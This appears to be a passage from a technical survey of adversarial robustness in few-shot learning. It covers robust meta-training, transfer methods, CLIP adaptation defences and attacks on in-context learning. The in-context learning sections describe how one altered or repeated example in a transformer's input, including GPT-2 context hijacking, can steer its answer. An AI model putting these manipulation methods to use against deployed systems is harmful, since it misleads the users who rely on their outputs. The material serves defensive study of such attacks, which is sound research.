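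To choose which images to label, Bae and colleagues compute the features of all the unlabelled images, fit one Gaussian cluster for each image they will label, and pick the most central image of each cluster. This fits the margin argument, since an example near the centre of its class is less likely to tilt the boundary. Their method often clearly outperformed other ways of choosing images for a new task, but choosing support images carefully during meta-training brought no significant benefit.

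Practical gains are usually much smaller than 17 points. In *Automatic Combination of Sample Selection Strategies for Few-Shot Learning*, Pecher, Srba and colleagues (2024) compared 23 ways of choosing examples on prototypical networks, MAML and ordinary fine-tuning, among other methods. With these three learners, most strategies did no better than random choice. Selection gained about two points on average on image datasets with many noisy pictures or very uneven classes, but only about 0.1 on cleaner datasets. The advantage was greatest with few examples per class and disappeared at around 30 to 40.

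Many of these strategies score each image separately, which may be part of the problem if the harm comes from combinations of images. *Active few-shot segmentation by reinforcing data selection* (2026) describes a method that evaluates the support set as a whole, for learners that outline anatomical structures in medical images. The method did better than two others that rank images one by one, at every support-set size tested. One of the sets it selected included a distorted image that none of the other methods picked. An image that looks like a poor example may be useful if it covers variation missing from the rest of the set.

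The choice of examples still matters with large pretrained models. *One Subspace Is Not Enough* (2026) tests ways to detect defects from a few images, using features from DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. The choice of support set often changed the results as much as the choice of method did. The researchers therefore compared methods on identical support sets and repeated each comparison with ten random draws.

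## Training few-shot learners to be robust

Adversarial training only during adaptation did little to make MAML robust on photographs, probably because 25 images are too few to learn robust features from. Meta-training uses tens of thousands of images, so it is a more promising stage for making a few-shot learner robust.

### Where attacks can enter meta-training

In meta-training, a developer can attack the support images of the inner loop, the query images of the outer loop, or both. In robust transfer, the developer instead adversarially trains the feature extractor as an ordinary classifier of all the training classes, without dividing the data into tasks, then puts a few-shot classifier on top.

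| Method | Support images in training | Query images in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meta-training | Clean | Clean |
| ADML, first half | Attacked | Clean |
| ADML, second half | Clean | Attacked |
| Adversarial querying | Clean | Attacked |
| Robust transfer | None | None |

Yin and colleagues built ADML, short for adversarial meta-learner, on MAML in 2018. For each task it adapts twice from the same starting point $\theta$, once to attacked support images and once to clean ones:

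$$\phi_{\text{adv}} = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta, S_{\text{adv}}), \qquad \phi_{\text{clean}} = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta, S_{\text{clean}}).$$

It then measures the loss of $\phi_{\text{adv}}$ on clean queries and the loss of $\phi_{\text{clean}}$ on attacked queries, and updates $\theta$ to lower both. The aim is to find a starting point from which adapting to one kind of image also works for the other.

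After adapting to clean support images on 5-shot mini-ImageNet, ADML correctly classified 59.38% of clean queries and 57.03% of attacked ones. Ordinary MAML's accuracy on the attacked queries was 36.65%. A simpler method that mixed clean and attacked images in both loops reached 41.65%, so ADML's swapping of clean and attacked images between the loops seemed to matter.

The attacked images in training and testing came from the same fixed VGG16 network, so ADML could learn to handle that network's patterns without becoming hard to fool in general. When Goldblum and colleagues reimplemented ADML and attacked it directly with 20-step PGD at 8/255, its robust accuracy was 18.49%.

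### Adversarial querying

Goldblum and colleagues attack only the queries, and they compute each attack against the classifier that has just adapted. Their method, adversarial querying, solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta,\ g_\theta(S)),\ y\big)\Big],$$

where $g_\theta(S)$ is the result of adapting to the clean support set $S$. The training loop is the usual one for meta-learning with one extra step. Once the learner has adapted, PGD alters each query to raise the adapted classifier's loss, and the outer loop then lowers the loss on these altered queries instead of the clean ones.

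The method works with any learner whose adaptation is differentiable. Users adapt the trained learner to clean images in the usual way.

Adversarial training takes longer than standard training, though not always in proportion to the extra attack steps. An epoch took about 11 minutes instead of 4 for R2-D2, and 93 minutes instead of 20 for MetaOptNet. The attack can keep the adapted classifier fixed, so it doesn't have to repeat the adaptation at every PGD step.

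The table gives accuracy on 5-shot mini-ImageNet, with 20-step PGD at 8/255 as the attack:

| Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| R2-D2, ordinary meta-training | 73.02% | 0.00% |
| R2-D2, robust transfer | 39.13% | 25.33% |
| ADML | 47.75% | 18.49% |
| R2-D2, adversarial querying | 57.87% | 31.52% |

Adversarial querying lowers clean accuracy by 15 points but does better than both alternatives on clean and robust accuracy. With MAML, prototypical networks and MetaOptNet, its robust accuracy was also 5.0 to 5.7 points higher than that of robust transfer. This may be because meta-training shapes the features for the classifier that will use them, whereas robust transfer shapes them for a classifier of 64 known classes.

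The comparison with ADML is less fair, because ADML uses MAML and the adversarial querying result in the table uses R2-D2. When adversarial querying also uses MAML, its robust accuracy is 23.07%, which is 4.6 points higher than ADML's, but its clean accuracy is 33.45%, which is 14.3 points lower.

Stronger attacks widened the gap in robust accuracy between adversarial querying and robust transfer. With 20 random restarts of PGD, R2-D2's robust accuracy fell from 31.52% to 30.31% when it was trained with adversarial querying, and from 25.33% to 19.75% when it was trained with robust transfer. On CIFAR-FS, the adversarially queried R2-D2 had 59.68% accuracy against attacks made on another robust network and 44.80% against direct PGD. Transferred attacks are normally weaker than direct ones, so there is no sign here that the learner merely hides its gradients. However, Goldblum and colleagues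 did not use AutoAttack.

Some defences need no adversarial training. DefenseGAN, for example, replaces each query image with the closest image that a generative network can produce. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, an ordinary R2-D2 with DefenseGAN reached 35.15% clean accuracy and 28.05% robust accuracy, compared with 69.25% and 44.80% for adversarial querying.

### The limits of one example per class

With one support image per class, adversarial querying does not always give the highest robust accuracy. On mini-ImageNet, a prototypical network reached 18.06% with transfer and 17.69% with adversarial querying.

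Neither figure shows useful robustness. In a task with five equally common classes, a program that ignores the picture and always gives the same answer is right 20% of the time, and no perturbation can lower its accuracy. Of the eight robust accuracies that Goldblum and colleagues report for transfer and adversarial querying on 1-shot mini-ImageNet, only one exceeds 20%: R2-D2 with adversarial querying, at 20.59%. The prototypical network had a clean accuracy of 25.58% with transfer and 33.31% with adversarial querying, so the transfer version's tiny advantage under attack may only mean that it was closer to guessing.

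The problem is less severe on CIFAR-FS, which has smaller photographs. R2-D2 with adversarial querying had 52.38% clean and 32.33% robust accuracy from one image per class. The prototypical network's robust accuracy was almost the same with transfer (26.25%) as with adversarial querying (26.48%).

### Why clean support images work better

Goldblum and colleagues argue for attacking only the query images during meta-training and leaving the support images clean. The user wants a classifier that resists attack after learning from ordinary pictures, and the loss on attacked queries after clean adaptation measures this directly. Attacking the support images as well would prepare the learner to adapt from attacked pictures instead.

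Their experiments with MAML mostly agree. On 5-shot mini-ImageNet, attacking both sets gave 29.98% clean and 22.55% robust accuracy, both slightly lower than when attacking queries alone. On 5-shot Omniglot, robust accuracy fell from 95.85% to 77.73%, which is lower than the 82.28% of MAML with no defence. It recovered to 95.65% when the user also attacked the support images while adapting, because the learner had come to depend on attacked support images.

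Attacking both sets did raise MAML's robust accuracy on 1-shot mini-ImageNet, from 17.90% to 19.07%, but this is again below the 20% that a model would get by always giving the same answer.

Adapting fewer layers made a clearer difference. When MAML adapted only its final layer, in both training and testing, clean accuracy on 5-shot mini-ImageNet rose from 33.45% to 40.06% and robust accuracy from 23.07% to 25.15%. Freezing the earlier layers probably helps because it preserves the robustness they learned in meta-training. Otherwise, adaptation updates them with several gradient steps on a few clean images, and nothing in those steps maintains robustness.

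The method of fitting the final layer also affects robustness. With the same feature extractor and adversarial querying, robust accuracy was 31.52% for R2-D2's ridge regression, 28.39% for class averages and 24.68% for a support vector machine. A wide margin between features did not help, as with ordinary meta-training.

Developers can also replace the query loss with TRADES, a loss with an adjustable balance between accuracy and stability. On 5-shot mini-ImageNet, a weight of 3 on stability raised R2-D2's robust accuracy to 32.30% but lowered its clean accuracy to 51.51%. A weight of 6 gave 22.04% robust accuracy and 34.29% clean accuracy, both lower than with plain adversarial querying.

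### Robust features without meta-learning

Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*, challenged the idea that robust few-shot learning needs meta-learning, which the poor results of robust transfer had seemed to support. They trained a feature extractor on batches from all the training classes, using ordinary adversarial training with seven-step PGD at 8/255. They then froze it and fitted a classifier to the clean support images of each new task.

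They made two additions. The first is weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the extractor's weights during training and uses that average afterwards. The second is a calibrated version of class averages. For a support image with features $z$, the method finds the two training classes whose average features, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, are closest to $z$, and computes

$$\mu = \frac{z + \mu_1 + \mu_2}{3}.$$

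When a class has several support images, the method averages their centres, then assigns a query to the class whose centre points in the direction most similar to the query's. A single picture of a wolf may be unusual, but the averages for two breeds of dog, each taken over hundreds of pictures, should pull the wolf centre towards a more typical position.

The table compares the methods on 5-shot mini-ImageNet with different feature extractors. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

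| Feature extractor | Adversarial querying | Transfer, linear layer | Transfer, calibrated averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 59.32%, 32.18% | 61.35%, 30.63% | 61.30%, 33.41% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 57.11%, 33.62% | 62.93%, 30.52% | 63.60%, 36.06% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 62.41%, 33.62% | 72.11%, 32.29% | 70.13%, 35.40% |
| DenseNet121 | 56.65%, 17.77% | 57.45%, 27.89% | 58.59%, 32.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.97%, 16.69% | 59.84%, 27.11% | 60.92%, 33.87% |

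Transfer with calibrated averages has the highest robust accuracy in every row. On 1-shot tasks, it was also the most robust with four of the five extractors, and was slightly behind with WideResNet-28-10 (22.91% against 23.81%). On CUB, a collection of bird photographs in which the new classes closely resemble the training ones, its 5-shot robust accuracy was 44.33%, compared with 37.10% for adversarial querying.

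With a plain linear layer, however, transfer was less robust than adversarial querying on the ResNet and both WideResNets, so meta-learning did help those networks when transfer had no calibrated classifier. Transfer with the plain layer was more robust only on the DenseNets, where adversarial querying did so badly that its settings may not have suited the network. Subramanya and Pirsiavash found it difficult to scale meta-learning with PGD to large networks.

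In *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning through Simple Transfer*, Subramanya and Pirsiavash measured how much each addition improved a ResNet18's robust accuracy on 5-shot tasks. Ordinary adversarial training with a linear layer gave 27.96%. Weight averaging raised this to 30.63%, and the calibrated classifier raised it to 33.41%. Adversarial querying gave 32.18%, and adding weight averaging to it didn't help. The paper does not report a test of the calibrated classifier on adversarially queried features, which would have separated the effect of the features from that of the classifier.

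The calibration works partly because it leaves little to fit. An earlier method also estimates how each class's features vary, but then draws many artificial examples in feature space and trains a classifier on them. With weight averaging, it gave only 19.49% robust accuracy on 5-shot tasks. The artificial examples are all clean, and because they aren't images, they have no pixels to attack during training.

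Other attempts to use the support images more intensively also failed. Attacking them with PGD while fitting the linear layer lowered 1-shot robust accuracy from 19.56% to about 19%. Retraining the last block of the ResNet lowered 5-shot robust accuracy from 30.6% to 28.33%, and retraining the last two blocks lowered it to 25.72%. These retraining results agree with what Goldblum and colleagues found when MAML adapted only its final layer.

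### Is meta-learning needed?

It is unclear from the published comparisons whether meta-learning gives any advantage, because results vary more between versions of the same method than between methods. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, Subramanya and Pirsiavash measured 34.24% robust accuracy for adversarial querying on a ResNet18 and 39.13% for their own method. But Goldblum and colleagues had reported 44.80% for adversarial querying with R2-D2, using the same number of PGD steps and the same perturbation budget. On mini-ImageNet, transfer with a ResNet-12 and calibrated averages did better than adversarial querying, reaching 38.83% compared with the 31.52% originally reported. Its accuracy was still 38.62% after 200 PGD steps.

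Some comparisons also use easier attacks. One of Subramanya and Pirsiavash's tests follows a 2021 study of robust MAML by Ren Wang and colleagues, which allowed a change of only 2/255 on mini-ImageNet. In that test, Subramanya and Pirsiavash's method had 35.59% robust accuracy with a ResNet18, and robust MAML had 19.94%. Adversarial querying had 20.05%, close to the 20.52% that Subramanya and Pirsiavash measured for it on 1-shot tasks at 8/255. Since a smaller budget can only weaken an attack, one of the two versions of adversarial querying must have been much better trained.

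The evidence shows that robust few-shot classification is possible without meta-learning. The common requirement seems to be a feature extractor that was exposed to attacks during its long training and stays fixed afterwards. Transfer learning is also easier to combine with new defences for fixed classifiers. It reduced training time only modestly, from 100 hours to about 90 for a WideResNet-28-10.

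One such combination uses interval bound propagation, which computes a range of values that each unit in a network could take if every pixel changed by any amount within the budget. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, no allowed perturbation can change the answer. Subramanya and Pirsiavash trained a ResNet18 this way with a budget of 8/255 and tested it on 1-shot CIFAR-FS. Its accuracy was 37.72% on clean images and 28.12% under PGD. It provably classified 23.25% of queries correctly under any allowed perturbation, only slightly more than the 20% that a constant answer would get.

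### A learned training rule

In *Learning to Learn from Mistakes*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) used meta-learning to try to transfer a robust way of training rather than robust features. They replaced the fixed update rule of gradient descent with a small recurrent network, the optimiser, which receives the slope of the loss for each weight, keeps a memory of earlier steps and outputs the next change to that weight.

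The optimiser first learned by training a network on clean and attacked images from half of the training data. It then trained a new network on the other half, using only clean images. If the optimiser had learned to favour weights that resist attack, the new network would be robust without the extra computation of making adversarial examples for it.

On MNIST, the new network's loss on attacked images was similar to that of a network trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, and sometimes lower. An optimiser trained without attacks did clearly worse. On CIFAR-10 with PGD, the improvement over Adam was small.

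These results are weak evidence for a defence. The paper plots losses but gives no robust accuracies. The networks were small and trained for only 100 steps on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. The paper also describes the second stage inconsistently, since the text mentions clean training data while a caption mentions attacked images too. The optimiser did not generalise to other activation functions or to clearly different network designs. This was also not few-shot learning in the usual sense, because half of MNIST is 30,000 images.

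### Training against support attacks

All the results so far in this section, except some of ADML's, concern altered queries. To train against support attacks, a developer would move the perturbation inside the adaptation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x,\ g_\theta(S+\boldsymbol{\delta})),\ y\big)\Big].$$

Each attack step then has to backpropagate through the adaptation. This takes more computation than adversarial querying, especially for learners such as MAML that take many gradient steps. The experiments in which Goldblum and colleagues attacked both sets do not test this objective, because they attacked support images as in ordinary adversarial training, to make adaptation harder, and not to cause errors on later clean queries.

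ADML comes closer, because half of its objective measures loss on clean queries after adaptation to attacked support images. When Yin and colleagues attacked all 25 support images of a mini-ImageNet task, MAML's accuracy on clean queries fell from 61.45% to 41.49%, while ADML's fell only from 59.38% to 58.06%. When they attacked 40% of each class's images, MAML scored 56.74% and ADML 58.12%. But the attacked images were again generated with the fixed VGG16 used in training. An attacker who optimises the support images against ADML itself might do far more damage.

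Robust features should give some protection against altered support images in learners that freeze their extractor, because those images can affect the classifier only through their features. Suppose a prototypical network has one feature and class averages at 1 and 5. If no allowed perturbation can move a feature by more than 0.2, altering every support image of the first class moves its average by at most 0.2 and the boundary by at most 0.1. In the calibrated averages of Subramanya and Pirsiavash, the support image makes up only a third of each centre, which would reduce the effect further unless the attack also changed which training classes are closest. Neither they nor Goldblum and colleagues tested support attacks, so this is only a prediction.

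Agarwal and colleagues found that training MetaOptNet on the worst natural support sets protected it on the training classes but not on new ones. A defence against altered support images would also have to work on new classes.

### Tuning CLIP on a few attacked images

Most recent work starts from CLIP. Ghiasvand and colleagues' AdvCLIP-LoRA combines adversarial training with LoRA, which learns small corrections to CLIP's weights. The method alternates between strengthening a perturbation and adjusting the corrections to classify the perturbed images. In the algorithm as written, all images in a batch share one perturbation, which carries over to the next step, whereas standard adversarial training computes a new one for every image.

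The number of attack steps per training step controls the balance between clean and robust accuracy. On ImageNet with 16 images per class, one attack step gave 72.03% clean and 30.24% robust accuracy, while ten gave 67.00% and 57.56%. Ordinary LoRA gave 73.41% and 5.51%. The next table gives results with ten steps. The test attack was 20-step PGD with a budget of 2, apparently measured in brightness levels.

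| Dataset | Clean, 1-shot | Robust, 1-shot | Clean, 16-shot | Robust, 16-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 42.88% | 22.38% | 67.00% | 57.56% |
| Caltech101 | 77.51% | 40.76% | 96.09% | 91.98% |
| Food101, dishes | 64.52% | 34.47% | 82.75% | 62.17% |
| DTD, textures | 42.12% | 6.14% | 68.28% | 58.69% |

Adversarial adaptation worked here even though CLIP had no robust training beforehand, but the conditions were much easier than those in which it failed with MAML. The perturbation budget was a quarter as large, CLIP had learned from far more images, and it adapted on 16,000 ImageNet images, 16 for each of 1,000 classes. The method was much weaker with one image per class. On Flowers102, robust accuracy rose from 10.79% with one image per class to 77.75% with four. Training also ran for more steps when there were more images, which may explain part of the increase.

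In 2026, *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* reported results for CLBP, a method that leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. It uses the class names to produce extra inputs for the image encoder, then uses the resulting image features to adjust the wording of the text prompts for each image. It does this for 32 randomly altered views of each query and gives more weight to views whose features agree.

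After training on 16 attacked images per class, CLBP averaged 72.67% clean accuracy across 11 datasets and 65.08% robust accuracy under 100-step PGD at 1/255. The next best method, FAP, which learns one fixed set of prompts, averaged 65.32% and 34.61%. With one training image per class, CLBP still had 41.13% robust accuracy.

The random views make these figures hard to trust, because averaging over altered copies of a query can look like a strong defence even without training. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), this averaging raised plain CLIP's average robust accuracy at 1/255 to 33.28%, against an attacker who knew the weights but not what the user did to the images. In CLBP's own ablation, the method still had 84.46% robust accuracy on Caltech101 without any of its three main components, compared with 92.01% for the full version.

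A better attack draws new random views at each step and averages the gradient over them. With four draws per step, also at 1/255, this attack reduced the accuracy of 16-shot CLBP to 60.37% on Caltech101 and from 57.57% to 19.28% on DTD. Under ordinary PGD, FAP's accuracy was 67.33% on Caltech101 and 31.33% on DTD. Averaging over random views should make little difference to an attack on FAP, because its prompts are fixed. CLBP therefore seems to fall behind FAP on both datasets, where it had held a large lead.

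Under the same attack, a version of CLBP trained only on attacked ImageNet pictures kept 73.14% accuracy on Caltech101 and 28.72% on DTD. So adapting to 16 attacked images per class of the new dataset had, surprisingly, made it less robust, by 12.8 points on Caltech101 and 9.4 on DTD. The paper's AutoAttack test doesn't resolve the doubt, because it uses only the two versions of Auto-PGD and leaves out Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

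AdvCLIP-LoRA's 57.56% on ImageNet at 2/255 is the more convincing of the two results because the method uses no random views. However, Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it with FGSM and PGD, and AutoAttack could well give a lower figure. Both methods also start from ordinary CLIP features. Based on the experiments with meta-learners, starting from an adversarially trained encoder instead might allow robust adaptation with fewer images and against larger perturbations.

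## Transformers that learn from examples in their input

A transformer is a network that uses attention layers to combine the items in a sequence. Some transformers can learn a task from labelled examples in that sequence without changing their parameters, which is called in-context learning. The user puts the examples and the query into one input, and the network returns the query's label in a single pass. SNAIL, the few-shot learner from 2017 that reads its support set as a sequence, already worked this way.

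The transformer's parameters stay fixed, but its answer depends on the examples in its input, so an attacker can alter either the examples or the query, as with any few-shot learner. Most research on these attacks uses lists of numbers instead of photographs, because researchers can prove results about a simplified transformer on such data.

### An attention layer as a gradient step

An attention layer scores how well each example matches the query, then adds up information from the examples, giving more weight to those with higher scores. A standard layer first passes the scores through a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, just as a classifier does to turn class scores into probabilities. Linear attention uses the raw scores instead.

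With that simplification, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one attention layer can do the work of one gradient step. Take a linear model that predicts a number $y$ from a list $x$ as $w \cdot x$, and let its loss on $N$ examples be $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$. If all the weights start at zero, one gradient step of size $\eta$ gives

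$$w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w \cdot x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

The last expression, which doesn't contain $w$, multiplies each example's label by the example's match with the query and adds up the results. A linear-attention layer can do this directly.

Suppose $\eta = 1$ and there are two examples, (1, 2) with label 1 and (−1, 0) with label −1. The gradient step gives $w = (1, 1)$, so the query (1, 1) gets a score of 2. The attention layer computes the query's dot products with the examples, which are 3 and −1. It multiplies these by the labels to get 3 and 1, then averages them to get the same score of 2.

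When the labels are 1 and −1 and both classes have equally many examples, $w$ is proportional to the difference between the two class averages. A prototypical network's boundary between two classes depends on the same difference, but computed from learned features.

Training can find this solution. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on random regression tasks, its weights matched their construction, apart from a harmless rescaling. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of this kind can't do better than one step of gradient descent on such tasks. Additional layers can act as additional steps. Full transformers are more complicated, and von Oswald and colleagues expected gradient descent to explain only part of how these models learn from examples.

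### Steering the answer with one altered example

A rule that averages over the examples has no protection against one extreme value. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, proved that an attacker who replaces a single example can make a one-layer linear transformer give any answer to a clean query. With $M$ examples, the trained model predicts

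$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\,(x_i^{T} W x),$$

where $W$ is a matrix that stays fixed after training. The attacker controls one term of the sum. Knowing the query and the other examples, the attacker can calculate how large that term must be, and can then reach it by changing either the label $y_i$ or the numbers in $x_i$.

Suppose there are 40 examples and the other 39 terms add up to 78, so the prediction would be about 2 without the attack. To change it to −5, the attacker needs all 40 terms to add up to −200, so the altered term has to be −278. If the altered example has $x_i^{T} W x = 4$, a label of −69.5 produces that term.

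This change is much easier to notice than a faint change to a support photograph. The theorem does not limit the size of the perturbation, and labels in these tasks typically lie within about 10 of zero, so a user who looked at the examples would notice −69.5 at once. Anwar and his co-authors attribute the vulnerability to the learned rule's inability to recognise and discard outliers. Ordinary least squares, the textbook method for such problems, has the same weakness. FCert, the few-shot defence, avoids it by discarding the largest and smallest distances.

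Anwar and colleagues also trained transformers with standard attention and the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, on tasks with 40 examples of 20 numbers each. They no longer had a formula for the attack, so they used gradients to find one that worked. Changing the numbers in one example brought an eight-layer model's answer very close to the attacker's target. When they changed only labels, they usually had to change several.

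Adversarial training worked better than the researchers expected. Models trained against attacks on three examples were also much more robust when the attacker altered seven. Adding 100,000 steps of adversarial training to an already trained model helped about as much as 500,000 steps from scratch. Training against altered inputs reduced accuracy on clean tasks by almost nothing, and training against altered labels reduced it somewhat more. The tasks were simple regression problems, and the researchers warn that the success may not carry over to harder ones.

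The attacks transferred well between models with three or six layers that differed only in their random starting parameters, but poorly between larger ones. Attacks calculated for the linear transformer caused large errors in GPT-2-style models but did not make them predict the chosen value. The researchers suspect that large transformers learn rules that differ from gradient descent and from one another. Oldewage and colleagues had found a similar limit with Simple CNAPs, where jointly optimised support images did much less damage to a slightly different model.

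Altering a fixed number of examples did less harm in longer inputs, which had more clean examples, but altering a fixed share of the examples did about the same harm at every length. Adding layers did not consistently help.

### Correct examples that pull the answer over

Depth did help against a milder attack, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*. The attacker takes an input that closely resembles the query but lies just across the class boundary, so its true label is the opposite one, and repeats it many times. All the examples are labeled correctly, as in the misleading support sets that Agarwal and colleagues built from unaltered photographs.

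They illustrate the effect with GPT-2. The model completes a sentence about the tennis player Rafael Nadal's best sport with "tennis". If the input first repeats enough times that Nadal is not good at basketball, the model completes the sentence with "basketball" instead. This took two repetitions with the 12-layer version, eight with the 24-layer version and 11 with the 36-layer version. The larger versions also have wider layers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

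Their theory does isolate it. It treats $L$ layers of linear attention as $L$ gradient steps on the examples, starting from a direction learned in training. If each training task had $n$ examples, the best step size is roughly proportional to $1/(nL)$, so deeper models take smaller steps.

Smaller steps reduce the influence of a repeated example. Each step moves the model's output for that example towards its label by a share of the remaining distance. Suppose a one-layer model moves 80% of the way in one step. An eight-layer model taking eight steps of 10% each leaves $0.9^8 \approx 43\%$ of the distance, so it moves only 57% of the way. Most of this benefit comes from the first few layers. Two layers already reduce the movement to 64%, and no number of layers can reduce it below 55%.

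As Li and colleagues added misleading examples to the input of linear transformers, the models' accuracy fell towards chance (50%). Deeper models were more accurate during this decline, and training on longer inputs delayed it.

The two results on depth are compatible. Small steps limit the influence of an example with an ordinary label, but an attacker who can choose any label can offset a smaller step with a more extreme label.

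### Altered rows in tables

In-context learning is already used in practice on tables. A tabular foundation model is a transformer that classifies rows, such as loan applications, using labelled rows in its input. Its developer pre-trains it once on artificial tables, and users then apply it to their own data without retraining.

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, which learned from up to 10,000 rows. They left those rows clean and altered only the row to be classified, keeping its values plausible. Their strongest attack tries gradients first, then an evolutionary search. Each table cell gives accuracy on clean rows, then accuracy under this attack, counting only rows of the positive class.

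| Model | Loans | Phishing links | Intensive-care survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7%, 9.0% | 97.1%, 25.2% | 70.7%, 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6%, 10.2% | 96.7%, 20.2% | 75.5%, 30.5% |
| XGBoost, decision trees | 67.9%, 10.3% | 97.4%, 16.3% | 80.4%, 35.7% |
| STG, a neural network | 66.0%, 52.6% | 93.3%, 56.9% | 77.6%, 63.6% |

The models that learn in context were about as fragile as XGBoost, a popular conventional method, and much more fragile than STG. The gradient attack alone would have understated this fragility. On phishing links, it left TabICL with 82.9% accuracy.

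An attack works better when the attacker has the exact examples the model learned from. The researchers prepared attacks on one copy of TabPFNv2 and tried them on another, the target. When both copies had the same loan examples, the target's accuracy was 9.2%. It was 32.6% when the attacker's copy had different rows from the same source, and 46.0% when that copy had only a tenth of the target's rows. Keeping the examples private may therefore offer some protection, though the difference was much smaller on the intensive-care data, where the three accuracies were 30.8%, 35.4% and 36.9%.

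Djilani and colleagues compared two defences. The first fine-tunes the model's parameters on attacked rows. The second keeps the parameters fixed and changes the examples the model learns from. It divides the examples into five parts, attacks each part while the model learns from the other four, and puts the attacked rows back with their correct labels. After up to 20 rounds, the model uses the altered rows as its examples.

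Changing the examples worked better than fine-tuning. On loans, it raised TabPFNv2's accuracy under attack from 9.0% to 41.2%, while fine-tuning raised it to only 12.0%. On phishing links, accuracy under attack rose from 25.2% with no defence to 69.4% with changed examples and 31.2% with fine-tuning. Accuracy on clean rows hardly changed.

However, the gains depend on the attack used to make the examples. With examples made by the gradient attack alone, TabPFNv2's accuracy on loans under the full attack was 14.7%. The 41.2% was measured with the same attack that produced the examples, so a different attack might lower accuracy further. The method also had thousands of rows available, whereas adversarial training during adaptation failed for MAML on photographs, where there were only 25 examples.

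### Finding the strong features with one layer

A user with few examples needs a model that is already robust after pretraining. In this approach, as in adversarial querying, the developer attacks only the queries during training, and the user later supplies clean examples.

*Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) analyses a transformer with a single layer of linear attention. Each training task has one strong feature, equal to the label (1 or −1), and many weak features, each between zero and a small fraction $\lambda$ of the label. The position of the strong feature changes from task to task, so the model has to find it from the examples.

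They worked out the best parameters for this training. Without attacks, the best layer scores a query by adding up all its features, and the examples affect only the scale of the score. With attacks of moderate size, the best layer weights each feature roughly by its average strength in the examples.

Suppose a task has one strong feature of size 20 and 100 weak ones of size 1, and the attacker may change each by 2. The unweighted sum is 120, but the attack removes $2 \times 101 = 202$, so the predicted label flips. If each feature is weighted by its size, the score is $20 \times 20 + 100 \times 1 = 500$. The attack then removes $2 \times (20 + 100) = 240$, so the prediction stays correct.

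If strong features are 20 times as large as weak ones and the budget is about the size of a weak feature, the ordinary model fails once weak features outnumber strong ones by about 20 to 1. The adversarially trained model does not fail until the ratio reaches about 400 to 1. Both figures ignore constant factors.

Beyond some point, a single linear layer cannot represent a robust solution even when one exists. With $\lambda = 0.1$, 10,000 weak features and a budget of 0.08, the best parameters under adversarial training make the layer output zero for every query, although taking the sign of the largest feature would withstand any change of less than 0.5.

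The researchers also tested one-layer models on pairs of image classes, using attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels. On MNIST, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 4% to 72% and lowered clean accuracy only from 94% to 93%. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy from 21% to 34% and lowered clean accuracy from 68% to 64%. Robust accuracy of 34% is too low to be useful, because always choosing the same class would score 50% when the two classes are equally common.

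### The best possible classifier under attack

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) extended the analysis to several layers and to features of any strength. Its theorems concern the error rate, whereas the earlier ones bounded only the average score under attack.

An input in the new model is

$$x = y\,U a,$$

where $y$ is the label, 1 or −1, and $a$ is a list of $d$ hidden features drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The matrix $U$ is a random rotation (possibly with a reflection) that changes from task to task, while $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ stay the same. Every task therefore has the same hidden features, mixed in a new way, and the model has to work out the mixture from the examples.

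Suppose the hidden features are independent, with means $\mu_i$ and variances $\lambda_i$. A classifier with weights $w$ on these features has an average margin of $w \cdot \mu$, where the margin is the score multiplied by the correct label. An attacker with an L2 budget of $\varepsilon$ can reduce every margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. The lowest possible error rate under this attack comes from the weights

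$$w_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i + \tau}, \qquad \text{where } \tau \text{ solves} \qquad \tau\,\|w\|_2 = \varepsilon.$$

(Kumano writes the L2 budget as $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$.) No other classifier can do better, even one that knows the task's distribution exactly. Without an attack, $\tau$ is zero and the weights are $\mu_i/\lambda_i$, which favour features that vary little. As the budget grows, $\tau$ grows too, and the variances matter less compared with the means.

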